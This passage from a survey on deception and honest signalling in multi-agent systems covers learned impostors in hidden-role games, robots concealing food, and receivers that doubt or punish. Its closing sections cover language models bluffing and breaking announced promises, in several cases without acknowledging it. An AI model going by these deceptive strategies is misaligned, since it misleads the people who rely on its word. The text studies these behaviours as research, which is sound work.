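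The same shot may reveal much less if the observer doesn't know what the shooter can see. A shot toward the general is strong evidence if blue can see that red has found him, but weaker evidence if blue thinks red is unaware of him. The situation h must therefore be the red soldier's estimate of what blue thinks red has seen. This is a second-order *theory of mind*, a model of another agent's beliefs about oneself.

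Each agent estimates these beliefs with a second network that predicts what the others will do, which roles they have, and what they are predicting about the agent itself. During training, this network learns from the other agents' actual predictions, which a real impostor couldn't see. The experimenters can remove it after training because it is used only to calculate the bonus. A trained red soldier may therefore have learned habits that misled observers in training without still working out what each observer believes.

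Aitchison and colleagues did eight training runs, in two groups of four. Every agent had the second network, but only the red soldiers in one group received the bonus, which made up about a quarter of their reward. All the agents learned by proximal policy optimisation. The table gives results at the end of training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Red without the bonus | Red with the bonus |
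|---|---|---|
| Average probability that blue gave to players' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red's average game score | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

Blue identified roles less well when red had an incentive to mislead, but with only four runs in each group the intervals overlap. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deceived players did worse than if they had observed nothing, since a blue player who went by team sizes alone would score 0.659. Their conclusion is doubtful, because 0.659 is within the deceived group's interval and is hard to reproduce. The published averages are geometric, and the geometric average for a blue soldier that is certain of its own role and uses the probabilities above for the other five would be about 0.45.

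The bonus also slightly improved red's game score. If no game had run out of time, red's scores would correspond to winning about 6% of games without the bonus and 14% with it. The improvement appeared only at the end of training, and blue still learned to win, although more slowly.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) rates this kind of belief manipulation as a minimal risk because it needs a stable set of agents with identifiable roles, separate observable actions, and observers who reason about how likely each role is. These requirements also limit what the experiment can show about deception outside such games.

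### Concealment that only the task rewards

*AI Deception*, a 2025 review, distinguishes agents whose designers put deception into the objective from agents that come to deceive without an explicit incentive. The red soldiers with the bonus are in the first group. Their behaviour shows that networks can learn to mislead and that observers may be fooled, but only the improvement in their game score bears on whether the game itself rewards misleading. Red received no separate bonus in the mimic games, but it could earn reward only by being mistaken for blue, so its task was to deceive.

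In Rescue the General, Aitchison and colleagues calculated the bonus for every player, including those who never received it, so they could use it to measure deception. Red did not learn to mislead when it received only the game's own rewards. Either deception was worth less than the researchers expected, or a useful form of it was too hard to find. Blue soldiers acted honestly, which makes sense because they need to recognise one another to move the general.

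Green surprisingly began honestly and became increasingly deceptive, although it had no conflicting goal and no bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was pretending to be green, which made blue hostile to soldiers that seemed green, so green had to hide its role to survive. If so, red's imitation harmed green, much as too many mimics harm the toxic species they resemble. Aitchison and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by removing red to see whether green became honest again.

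Robots competing for food provide clearer evidence that a task can reward concealment. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007), groups of ten simulated robots searched a three-metre-square arena containing a food source and a poison source that looked the same from a distance. A robot gained a point for each moment it spent at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. It could emit blue light, visible to the others, without any direct penalty. But only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food could lose its place.

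Small neural networks controlled the robots, and the genes encoding these networks mutated and recombined over 500 generations. Floreano and colleagues varied whether the robots in a group were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether the next generation came from the best individuals or from the best groups. Each combination had 20 separate populations.

Useful signals evolved when the robots were identical or when whole groups were selected. When both conditions held, robots in 12 populations mostly lit up near food, and robots in the other eight mostly lit up near poison. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of 260 compared with 197, but populations that had settled on signalling poison didn't switch during the last 200 generations. If a robot had changed only its signals or only its response, the two would no longer have matched across the group.

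When robots were unrelated and selection favoured the best individuals, they tended to emit light far from the food. In 17 of the 20 populations, other robots were still attracted to the light. These groups did worse on average than groups whose lights the experimenters had disabled.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, investigated how this behaviour develops. They first made robots emit light at random half the time. Once the robots had learned to stay at the food, more of them gathered there, so the area became brighter. The light revealed the food's location although no robot used it as a signal, and from about the ninth generation robots were attracted to it.

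In a second experiment, the tendency to emit light could evolve too. To measure how much the light revealed, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by the amount of blue light, and recorded how often the food was in each. Their index is

I = (H_max − H)/H_max,

where H is the uncertainty about which of the ranked quarters holds the food and H_max is its value when all four are equally likely. I is 0 when the light reveals nothing and 1 when it always identifies the right direction. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. If the food was in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and equally often in each of the others, I would have about that value. Because following the light brought competitors, selection then favoured robots that stayed dark at the food. From about generation 50 onwards, they were less likely to emit light there than near the poison or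 elsewhere.

The robots never hid the food completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by lighting up. Selection against lighting up therefore weakened before the light stopped giving any information about food.

To check whether random mutations kept the robots lighting up, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment. Robots then lit up a third less often near food, but the light remained just as informative. They had also become better at finding food, so more of them gathered there and their combined light still indicated where it was.

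This helps explain why robots in the earlier experiment kept approaching blue light even though competitors tended to emit it away from the food. If eight robots at the food each emit light an eighth of the time, an average of one light is on there at any moment. A robot can therefore gain by following the light even though each competitor avoids lighting up at the food. Because the light was still weakly informative on average, "concealment" describes most of this behaviour better than "deception", although a light far from the food could mislead a robot that followed it. Measuring only how often individual robots signal would have missed the information that came from where they gathered.

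### Imitation between partners

Imitation can also help agents with shared goals escape from babbling. In *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, Cope and McBurney (2024) add a source of informative signals outside the two agents. The listener learns to respond to these signals, and the speaker can then get the same response by copying them.

They show why this may be necessary even if an optimiser adjusts both agents together. Suppose there are five equally likely states and the team earns 1 if the listener guesses the state correctly. The speaker can either send a signal or do something else that earns the team 0.5. If it never signals, the team averages 0.5 + 1/5 = 0.7, while a perfect code would earn it 1. A pair of agents that sometimes signals will outscore a pair that never does only if its listener guesses correctly more than 70% of the time after a signal. Random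 guessing gives 20%, and a small improvement on that isn't enough, so the optimiser can't develop the code gradually from silence.

An external source makes the jump easier by training the listener first. Once the listener responds correctly to each signal, only the speaker needs to change. Otherwise, both agents need the right mutation at the same time. In Cope and McBurney's model, if a large enough mutation occurs 1% of the time and the listener has five possible acts, the right change is at least 500 times as likely with a trained listener.

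Cope and McBurney tested the idea in a game where two agents must meet on the same tile to collect a resource. Each resource sometimes emits one of five signals, which reveal its direction to agents within range. An agent can also emit signals, but it can't move in the same step. The other agent can't tell whether a signal came from its partner or a resource. The table gives average rewards for each version over ten training runs with a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation.

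| Signals that agents and resources share | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.51 | 0.91 |
| One | 11.90 | 1.26 |
| None | 9.84 | 7.92 |

Agents that shared all their signals with the resources began improving earliest but ended with the lowest average performance. The best runs without shared signals did better than those with full sharing, because a listener benefits from knowing who is calling. When agents shared one signal with the resources, imitation increased as performance rose sharply, then became less common once performance levelled out. The average advantage of sharing one signal over sharing none is uncertain because results without sharing varied widely. The evidence is stronger that imitable signals made success much more consistent.

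This method might also help experimenters study agents with conflicting interests when the receivers would otherwise never start listening. The external source of honest signals would play the part of the toxic species. With Casey and colleagues' payoffs, it would have to send at least eight of every eleven signals for receivers to keep heeding them. Experimenters could later remove the source to test whether the agents' own messages could sustain that trust.

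### Hidden-role games since

Before Rescue the General appeared, researchers had used hidden-role games to study how agents detect impostors. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) described DeepRole, a system that beat human players and earlier programs at Avalon, a party game in which a few players secretly sabotage the group's missions. DeepRole did so by deducing roles from players' actions, without being rewarded for deceiving them.

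In *Hidden Agenda* (2022), agents learned to play a two-dimensional game with an impostor and no language. Training had three kinds of outcome: crewmates won mainly by finishing their tasks, crewmates won mainly by voting out the impostor, or the impostor won by freezing or voting out all but one crewmate. Aitchison and colleagues had also given their soldiers a way to vote players out, but the soldiers never learned to use it well. Agents' failure to expose an impostor in one environment is therefore weak evidence that learning agents can't do it.

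Some of these games can now be solved exactly. Five-player Avalon has at least 10⁵⁶ situations that a player might have to distinguish, but *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) shows how to simplify versions with up to six players without changing the equilibrium, and solves several of them. In the simplest versions, the results match values previously calculated by hand. Experimenters who use a solved version can compare an impostor's success with that of the best possible play, which nobody can yet do for Rescue the General.

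Bluffing has emerged from game rewards alone. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes Solly, an agent that learned a reduced form of Liar's Poker by playing against itself and reached the level of elite human players. It used one of the game's bidding options to bluff more often than people did. More recent work has turned to language models, which can defend a false role in words. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, they play a text version of Among Us, where impostors try to eliminate the crew and then join the discussion about whom to eject.

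## Training receivers to doubt, check and punish

A predator that meets warning colours can avoid the animal or eat it, but it can't test the animal or punish it for a false display. Most of the receivers described so far have the same limits. An experimenter can also let a receiver reason about why the sender chose a signal, run a check, punish senders it catches lying, or listen only to senders that bind themselves in advance. All of these methods have drawbacks, and honest senders often bear some of them.

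### Reasoning about the sender's reasoning

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, studied doubt in a game between a buyer and a seller of fruit. An apple and an orange lie at opposite ends of a corridor. The buyer walks to one of them and eats it while the seller watches. The seller then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's type, which is hidden from the seller, is how much it values each fruit. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The buyer gains the value of the fruit it eats minus the distance it walks, and then the value of the fruit it buys minus the price.

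A buyer that considers only the walk takes the apple whenever it values the apple at more than the distance. If it walks eight steps for an apple, the seller can infer that the apple is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charge just under 8.

Alon and colleagues number agents by how many layers of reasoning they use. Each agent assumes the other is exactly one level below it and calculates its best choice on that assumption.

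| Level | Agent | What it assumes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Nothing about the seller | Takes the fruit with the best value after the walk |
| 0 | Seller | The buyer is at level −1 | Takes the buyer's choice at face value and prices accordingly |
| 1 | Buyer | The seller is at level 0 | Sometimes takes the fruit it likes less, to make the other one cheaper |
| 2 | Seller | The buyer is at level 1 | Discounts choices that a scheming buyer would make anyway |
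| 3 | Buyer | The seller is at level 2 | Looks for any ruse that still works |

Suppose the buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, and the orange is nine steps away and the apple one. A level −1 buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 and charges just under 9, so the buyer gains about 0.5 more in the shop. A level 1 buyer eats the apple instead, at a loss of 0.5. A level 0 seller wrongly concludes that the apple is worth more than 1, but that rules out very little, so it charges about 5 for each fruit. The buyer then buys the orange and gains about 4.5. Deceiving the seller has raised the buyer's total gain from about 1 to about 4.

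A level 2 seller knows that a level 1 buyer would take an apple this close whichever fruit it preferred, so it ignores the choice and charges 5 for each fruit. Doubt barely raises the seller's income here, because the seller has dropped a false belief but still doesn't know how much the buyer wants the orange. An honest buyer would have paid almost 9 for it. The sceptical seller learns more from other choices than the naive one did. When the apple is seven steps away, a level 1 buyer tends to take it only if it values the apple at more than about 7.5, so the choice is stronger evidence that the buyer wants the apple.

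Unlike the red soldiers in Rescue the General, these agents receive no bonus for misleading or doubting. Both the ruse and the scepticism arise because each agent maximises its reward using a model of the other. When one fruit is very close, a test for positive listening would find none in the sceptical seller, even though ignoring the choice is then the seller's best response.

The level 3 buyer manages only small deceptions, mainly when the two fruits are about equally far away. Higher levels also require much more computation. An agent that considers M possible models of the other must solve M^k planning problems to reason at level k.

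### Doubting senders that aren't pretending

The sceptical seller always faced the scheming buyer it expected. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) instead pairs a sceptic with a simpler sender in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, the sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

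The simplest senders don't model the receiver. Some make random offers. Others start by offering nothing, then raise their offer after a rejection, up to a fixed limit, and lower it after an acceptance. A level 0 receiver can usually tell the two apart from the opening offer. It rejects low offers from a sender that responds to rejection, which pushes the offers up, but accepts almost anything from a random sender, because rejection wouldn't change the next offer.

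A level 1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a responsive sender would hardly ever make, and then offers as little as it can. The level 0 receiver believes it can't influence these offers and accepts them. A level 2 receiver recognises the pretence. It rejects low offers, which makes it look harder to please than it is, and some senders then offer more.

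The same sophistication is a disadvantage against simple senders. A level 2 receiver needs five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for a level 0 receiver, because it allows for the possibility of a trick. It loses more by misjudging responsive senders, which open by offering nothing. The level 2 receiver models only schemers, which would open higher, and random senders, so it treats the responsive sender as random and accepts its low offers. The sender would raise its offers after a rejection, but the receiver never rejects them and so never sees the evidence that would correct its mistake.

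### Noticing that no model fits

A receiver may be able to protect itself without understanding how it is being deceived. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) gave the level 0 receiver in the ultimatum game a way to notice when a sender's behaviour doesn't fit any type of sender it can represent. They compare the receiver to an ant that can't see through a parasite's disguise but can notice that the supposed ant eats but never works.

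After each round, the receiver runs two checks on every type of sender it knows. First, it checks whether the offers look typical of that type. It simulates many games against the type, compresses the real offers with gzip, a file-compression program, and compares the result with the simulated games. This helps expose a sender posing as random, because such a sender tends to repeat the same low offer, and a run of identical offers compresses better than a random sequence. Second, the receiver checks whether its own total reward is in the range it would expect from that type. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no type is left, the receiver rejects every offer until the end, even though this lowers its own reward too.

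The level 1 sender can predict exactly when the receiver will do this, so the threat affects the sender's behaviour from the start. It still poses as a random sender, but it has to vary its offers and give away more. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

A lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean the receiver is better off. If the sender's total falls from 9 to 2.5 and the receiver's from 3 to 1.5, the ratio falls by 44% even though the receiver's total has halved. Something similar happened with some settings, where the receiver earned less than half of what it earned without the checks. The best settings against one kind of sender were also not the best against another.

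Strict settings also raised false alarms against senders that really were random. With a reward setting of 0.3, the published algorithm accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated games. A random sender would fall outside that range about 60% of the time in any one round, and the receiver never reconsiders a type it has ruled out. Rejecting everything then only lowers the receiver's reward, because a random sender can't respond to the threat. Alon, Barnby and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence. They also suggest that receivers consider senders at every lower level, which could prevent the sceptic's mistake with simple senders.

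### Detectors with known error rates

Some lies leave traces that a receiver can test for, as when an employer checks a reference. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector to the ordinary signalling game. The detector raises an alarm with probability β when the message is false and α when it is true. The receiver sees the message and whether the alarm was raised, then acts.

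A detector alone may not make anyone honest. One example is Spence's market with equally common types, where a free claim to be a high worker replaces education. The detector flags false claims with probability β = 0.9 and true ones with probability α = 0.3. A low worker who admits the truth earns 1, the lowest possible wage, so every low worker claims to be high. The employer pays 1.25 after an alarm and 1.875 otherwise. The detector reduces the employer's average loss from 0.25 to about 0.16, but every worker still makes the same claim.

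Now suppose that anyone who sets off the alarm pays a fine F. If only high workers claim to be high, the employer knows that every alarm is false and pays 2 regardless, so the fine has to do all the deterring. A low worker would net 2 − βF by lying and 1 by telling the truth. A high worker nets 2 − αF by telling the truth and 1 by denying its ability. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium if

1/β ≤ F ≤ 1/α.

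With these error rates, lying stops being profitable at a fine of 1.11, and above 3.33 high workers prefer to keep quiet about their ability. At the lowest fine that works, a high worker loses α/β on average, or 0.33. The same rule held for education, where the cost of honesty depended on the ratio of the two types' prices. A detector that catches only 20% of lies but has a false-alarm rate of 5% is therefore cheaper for honest workers, who lose 0.25 on average. But the fine must then be at least 5, and one honest worker in twenty would pay it out of a wage of 2.

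Pawlick and colleagues study a harsher conflict, with no fine and a sender that always wants the receiver to guess its type wrongly, so full honesty is impossible. The table gives the equilibria for three detectors when the two types are equally common and correct guesses of either type are worth the same. The three detectors are equally good as measured by β − α, which is 0.6 for each.

| Lies detected (β) | False alarms (α) | Messages that are true | Types the receiver identifies |
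|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | Anywhere from 20% to 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

(For the 90% and 70% detectors, the printed formulas give 87.5% and 12.5% true messages, but the receiver would then have a clear preference where the equilibrium needs it to be indifferent. The figures in the table come from solving for that indifference.)

Detectors that raise many alarms encourage true messages because a false alarm makes the receiver doubt a true message, which is what this sender wants. With a detector that raises few alarms, the sender does better to lie and hope to escape detection. The receiver identifies the same share of types either way, but an experimenter who counted false messages would call one population honest and the other dishonest. Pawlick and colleagues' numerical results suggest that receivers do best when the two error rates are equal,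 as in the middle row.

Checking also stops helping when the receiver is already fairly sure of the sender's type. With the 90% detector, once more than three quarters of senders are of one type, the receiver does best to assume that type and ignore the alarm.

### Who pays for punishment

In the hiring example, the program collects the fine. If receivers have to punish liars themselves, they need a reason to, because a learning agent won't keep punishing if it only loses by doing so. *Costly signalling theories* (Fraser, 2011) reports that two overviews of animal signalling don't count signals kept honest by punishment as costly signals, partly because the punishment itself needs explaining. Fraser replies that this is no reason to exclude them, but an experimenter still has to explain the punishment.

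The Sir Philip Sidney game shows why it is hard to deter lies by punishing them. In the worked example, a beneficiary that isn't thirsty gains 0.32 by falsely asking for water. If signals are free and the donor later discovers half of all lies, a penalty of 0.64 is enough to deter them. Thirsty beneficiaries then lose nothing by signalling, and both players do better than when honesty depends on a signal that takes 0.32 from anyone who sends it. But punishing a lie after the fact doesn't recover the water, and because the donor has a 0.4 stake in its relative's survival, a penalty of 0.64 reduces the donor's own payoff by 0.256, on top of any effort punishment takes. In a single encounter, the donor would do better not to punish, so a beneficiary that knows this won't be deterred.

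*Evolution of honest signaling by social punishment* (2014) simulates the Sidney game with costly punishment, assumes that individuals are willing to punish, and compares four kinds of dishonesty they might punish. Punishing liars raised honesty significantly when the conflict of interest was moderate and signals had little or no cost. When the conflict was severe and signals were costly, punishing greedy responses helped, so receivers may need punishing too. Punishing individuals classed as timid or worried brought no clear improvement.

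*Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) models punishers that act out of self-interest. The modelled society is based on research on social insects and has three castes that differ in aggressiveness. Severe punishment eventually eliminated deception, but somewhat milder punishment let it persist.

For a sender that calculates its average payoff, a rare heavy fine deters as well as a frequent light one. In the hiring example, a fine of 100 on one lie in a hundred works as well as a fine of 1.11 on nine in ten. Learning agents may respond differently, because a sender facing the rare fine tells about a hundred lies before it is fined, and each unpunished lie earns it a reward. In *A Strategic Interaction Model of Punishment Favoring Contagion of Honest Behavior*, Cremene, Dumitrescu and Cremene (2014) simulated players on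 a grid with randomly varying payoffs and found that the probability of punishment did more than its severity to make honesty the predominant behaviour.

A receiver can also punish an unreliable sender by ignoring it, and loses little by doing so because the sender's signals are of little use. *How online misinformation works* (2025) cites observations that ground squirrels and vervet monkeys ignore or ostracise individuals that often give unreliable signals. The threat of losing influence can keep a sender honest, but only if the same agents meet again and recognise each other. Pairing anonymous agents at random in an experiment therefore removes this threat.

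Rich and Zollman (2015), in *Honesty through repeated interactions*, showed that repeated encounters can sustain honesty in the Sidney game even when nobody can detect deception directly. One conceivable method is for the donor to count requests. If an honest beneficiary is thirsty half the time, the chance that it will ask for water in ten encounters out of ten is about one in a thousand. A donor that stopped giving after ten requests in a row would rarely cut off an honest relative by mistake, but a relative cut off this way might die.

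Groups may instead leave punishment to an institution, such as the police, but somebody has to fund it. Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014) modelled this in *Sanctions as honest signals*, though for cooperation in general rather than lying. Members pay for the institution before anyone has cheated, so the payment can be a visible signal. Without that signal, the institution was stable only if it also punished people who didn't pay for it, and it could evolve only if people were free not to take part. Nobody has to fund a fine built into the program's reward function, so an experiment that uses one can show that senders respond to punishment, but not that a population of agents would keep punishing.

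### Binding the sender in advance

A receiver may also get useful information by insisting that the sender commit to a signalling policy. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender chooses and announces a policy and cannot depart from it after learning the type. The receiver uses the announced policy to interpret each signal by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a school writes letters to Rayco and wants as many graduates as possible placed in the demanding job. Half the graduates have high ability. Rayco's payoffs are the same as in Sally's case: 1 for a correct placement in the demanding job, 3 for a correct placement in the undemanding job, and 0 for a mismatch. If the school could not commit to a rule for writing the letters, they would be cheap talk and Rayco would ignore them.

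With commitment, the school needs only to make its advice worth following. This is the *obedience constraint*. Let φ(a | t) be the probability that the policy recommends action a for type t, and u(t, a) the receiver's payoff. For every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

Σ P(t) φ(a | t) [u(t, a) − u(t, a′)] ≥ 0.

If the school recommends every high-ability graduate and a share x of the others for the demanding job, the constraint is

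0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0) + 0.5 × x × (0 − 3) ≥ 0,

so x can be at most 1/3. The school can therefore place two thirds of its graduates in the demanding job, compared with half if every letter were honest and none if Rayco ignored its letters. Rayco averages 1.5, exactly what it would get without any letters, whereas full honesty would bring it 2. Commitment makes the letters believable, but the school keeps the whole benefit.

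At x = 1/3, Rayco is indifferent about following the advice, so a learning receiver could drift away from it. If the school recommended only 30% of its low-ability graduates, it would place 65% of all graduates, and Rayco would have a small but definite reason to follow the advice.

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts this approach to agents that learn over many steps. It gives two reasons why such agents tend to end up babbling. First, an untrained sender's messages are almost random, so the receiver quickly learns to ignore them. Second, the textbook solution gives the sender only as many signals as the receiver has actions, so each signal amounts to an order. The receiver can only obey or ignore these orders, and the sender's inevitable mistakes teach the receiver to ignore them.

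Lin and colleagues change how the sender learns by including a term in its update, the *signalling gradient*, for how a change in the signal would change the receiver's action. The sender may use more signals than there are actions, and training pushes it towards policies that satisfy an extended version of the obedience constraint. They report that the method worked in a recommendation-letter game and in a navigation task where sender and receiver had partly different goals.

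A sender that is still learning hasn't literally committed to a policy, since each update changes it. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that in a long interaction both agents learn each other's strategies, which has much the same effect as commitment. That is plausible only if the sender changes slowly enough for the receiver to keep up. An experimenter can enforce commitment more directly by freezing the sender's policy while the receiver learns to respond, then scoring the sender by the result.

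Li and colleagues also replaced the numerical signals with text. Language models play both roles, and the method searches for better strategies by adjusting their prompts instead of their weights. In the recommendation-letter game, the professor receives a written description of the student and writes a letter. The prompts express the commitment and the obedience constraint in words. The method reproduced the known results for the simple games and found effective persuasion strategies in courtroom and law-enforcement dialogues, where nobody can list every possible signal in advance.

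## Running the games with language models

A language model starts a signalling game with a vocabulary, some knowledge of game theory, and training that usually favours honesty. Unlike urn learners, it doesn't have to build a code from nothing, but it also learns much less while it plays. In most experiments its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, and only the prompt changes from round to round. If the prompt includes a record of earlier rounds, the model can respond to it, which researchers call *in-context learning*, but the effect disappears when the record is removed. A rate of lying measured with fixed weights therefore describes how an already trained model behaves in a game. An experimenter has to update the weights to find out whether the game's payoffs would teach a sender to lie.

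### Telling the truth plus a constant

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. Each model saw the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and sent one message. The game was not repeated, so the models could not learn from earlier rounds. The receiver was a statistical procedure, fitted to the recorded messages, that estimated the state from each message.

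The table compares the amount of information in the messages with the most that any equilibrium allows, on a scale where 0 is babbling and 1 is full revelation. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

| Bias | Ranges in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full revelation | 1.000 | 0.996 |
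| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models mostly reported the state plus their own bias. With a bias b of 0.12, a sender in state 0.30 would report 0.42. A receiver that took this number literally would choose exactly the action the sender wanted. A receiver fitted to such messages subtracts the 0.12, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing, and the sender's loss is b², or 0.0144. Its average loss would be higher, about 0.050, in the two-range equilibrium, where it reveals only which of two ranges the state is in. Because vagueness would have left the sender worse off, Hasani Balyani and colleagues don't conclude that the models are honest. Telling the models to maximise their payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

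The experimenters then told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has. Among the four reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The four models without such reasoning almost never did. The correct answers could come from calculation or recall, because the formula is standard and probably in the training data. To test this, the experimenters gave the models a number of ranges that is impossible at that bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the instruction and stated the true equilibrium ranges in 9% to 35% of messages. No other model did so in more than 2%, so it remains unclear whether GPT-5.5 relied on calculation or recall.

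The researchers nearly missed these results because their planned program read only the first number in each message, so it treated "Interval 7" as the value 7. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact boundaries of the seven-range equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the program scored it as a sender that distinguished two ranges. The researchers found the error by reading the messages themselves.

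### A bluffing game with a known answer

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) uses a game in which players can catch each other's false claims. Each of two players draws a private value from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. Each also sets a threshold and challenges any claim that reaches it. The player with the higher claim earns 3, and a tie earns each player 1. A challenged player loses 4 to the challenger if the claim was a bluff and gains 2 from the challenger if it was honest.

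If p is the probability that a claim is a bluff, a challenge is worth

4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2,

which is zero at p = 1/3. Below that share challengers should hold back, and above it they should challenge every time.

In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff, spreading their claims evenly over 3, 4, 5 and 6, and everyone else is honest. A player bluffs each of those numbers with probability 1/12 and claims it honestly with probability 1/6, so one in three such claims is a bluff. Players never challenge a 3, and they challenge a 4, 5 or 6 with probability 3/16, 6/16 or 9/16 respectively. Raising a bluff by one gains the player an expected 0.75 from comparing claims and loses the same amount (4 × 3/16) through extra challenges. Any bluff therefore nets 0.25, while admitting to a 1 or a 2 nets nothing.

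Bluffs make up a third of all claims in this equilibrium, but two thirds of the claims by players whose value is 3 or less. The table gives the share of bluffs among claims made with these low values, for the five models with enough valid answers.

| Player | Bluff rate with a value of 1 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
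| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% |

Three models come close to the benchmark, apparently by coincidence. In equilibrium, a player always bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3. If all those bluffs were claims of 4 or more, at least 42% of its high claims were false, and an opponent would have profited by challenging every high claim. A simple rule, that each language model bluffs at its own fixed rate whatever value it holds, predicted new choices at least as well as any game-theoretic model Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried.

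The models' weights were fixed, but each prompt included the history of a ten-round game. The average bluff rate was 57% in the first two rounds, 64% in the next two and 52% in the last two, so the models weren't learning to play the equilibrium.

An earlier version of the paper reported that the models converged to within 4% of the equilibrium rate. It gave that rate as 34%, a figure based on payoffs that the program did not use. Much of the convergence came from missing data. The program capped each answer at 1,024 tokens (fragments of words), and some reasoning models reached the cap before answering. The program then recorded a claim of 1, which counts as honest, for 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. The models never made these claims, but counting them lowered the average.

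The corrected data also show that wording can greatly change how often a model bluffs. When each model played against itself under the original instructions, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time. It bluffed 67% of the time under a formal description of the same rules and 65% under a bare list of payoffs. Claude Haiku stayed between 58% and 59% under all three versions. Only the original instructions used the word "bluff", and only the rewritten ones showed the player the range of claims available in each round, so either difference could explain GPT-4o-mini's change. Depending on the wording, an experimenter who tested only one version would have concluded that GPT-4o-mini was the most honest model in the group or that it bluffed about as often as is typical.

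### Private plans and public announcements

In other experiments, every player knows all the payoffs, and only each player's intended action is private. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six one-shot games. Each model saw every player's announcement, including one made in its own name, and then chose its action privately. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

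Some of these departures harmed nobody. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone suffers a large loss unless at least one player volunteers, which lowers that player's own payoff. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, one can withdraw without harming the group, provided the other doesn't. Shi and colleagues therefore classify each departure by its effect on the player and on the group, assuming that the others do as they announced. Most departures served the player's own interest. The number that also harmed the group depended partly on the game, because in some games every departure that benefits the player harms the group.

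"Promise" is also a strong word for these announcements, because the experimenters assigned them so that every model would face the same temptations. The models therefore hadn't chosen to mislead anyone. Another language model rated the explanations for 20,428 departures from the announcements and found that most models usually did not acknowledge breaking a promise.

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Afterwards it gave each of the others a trust score, which appeared in its next prompt. Agents could learn only from that record. The table gives each model's lowest and highest rates of broken announcements when it played with copies of itself.

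| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |

In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so misleading the others is rarely useful. (The paper attributes the whole range from 0% to 98.6% to a single model, but the two ends belong to Claude and Llama.)

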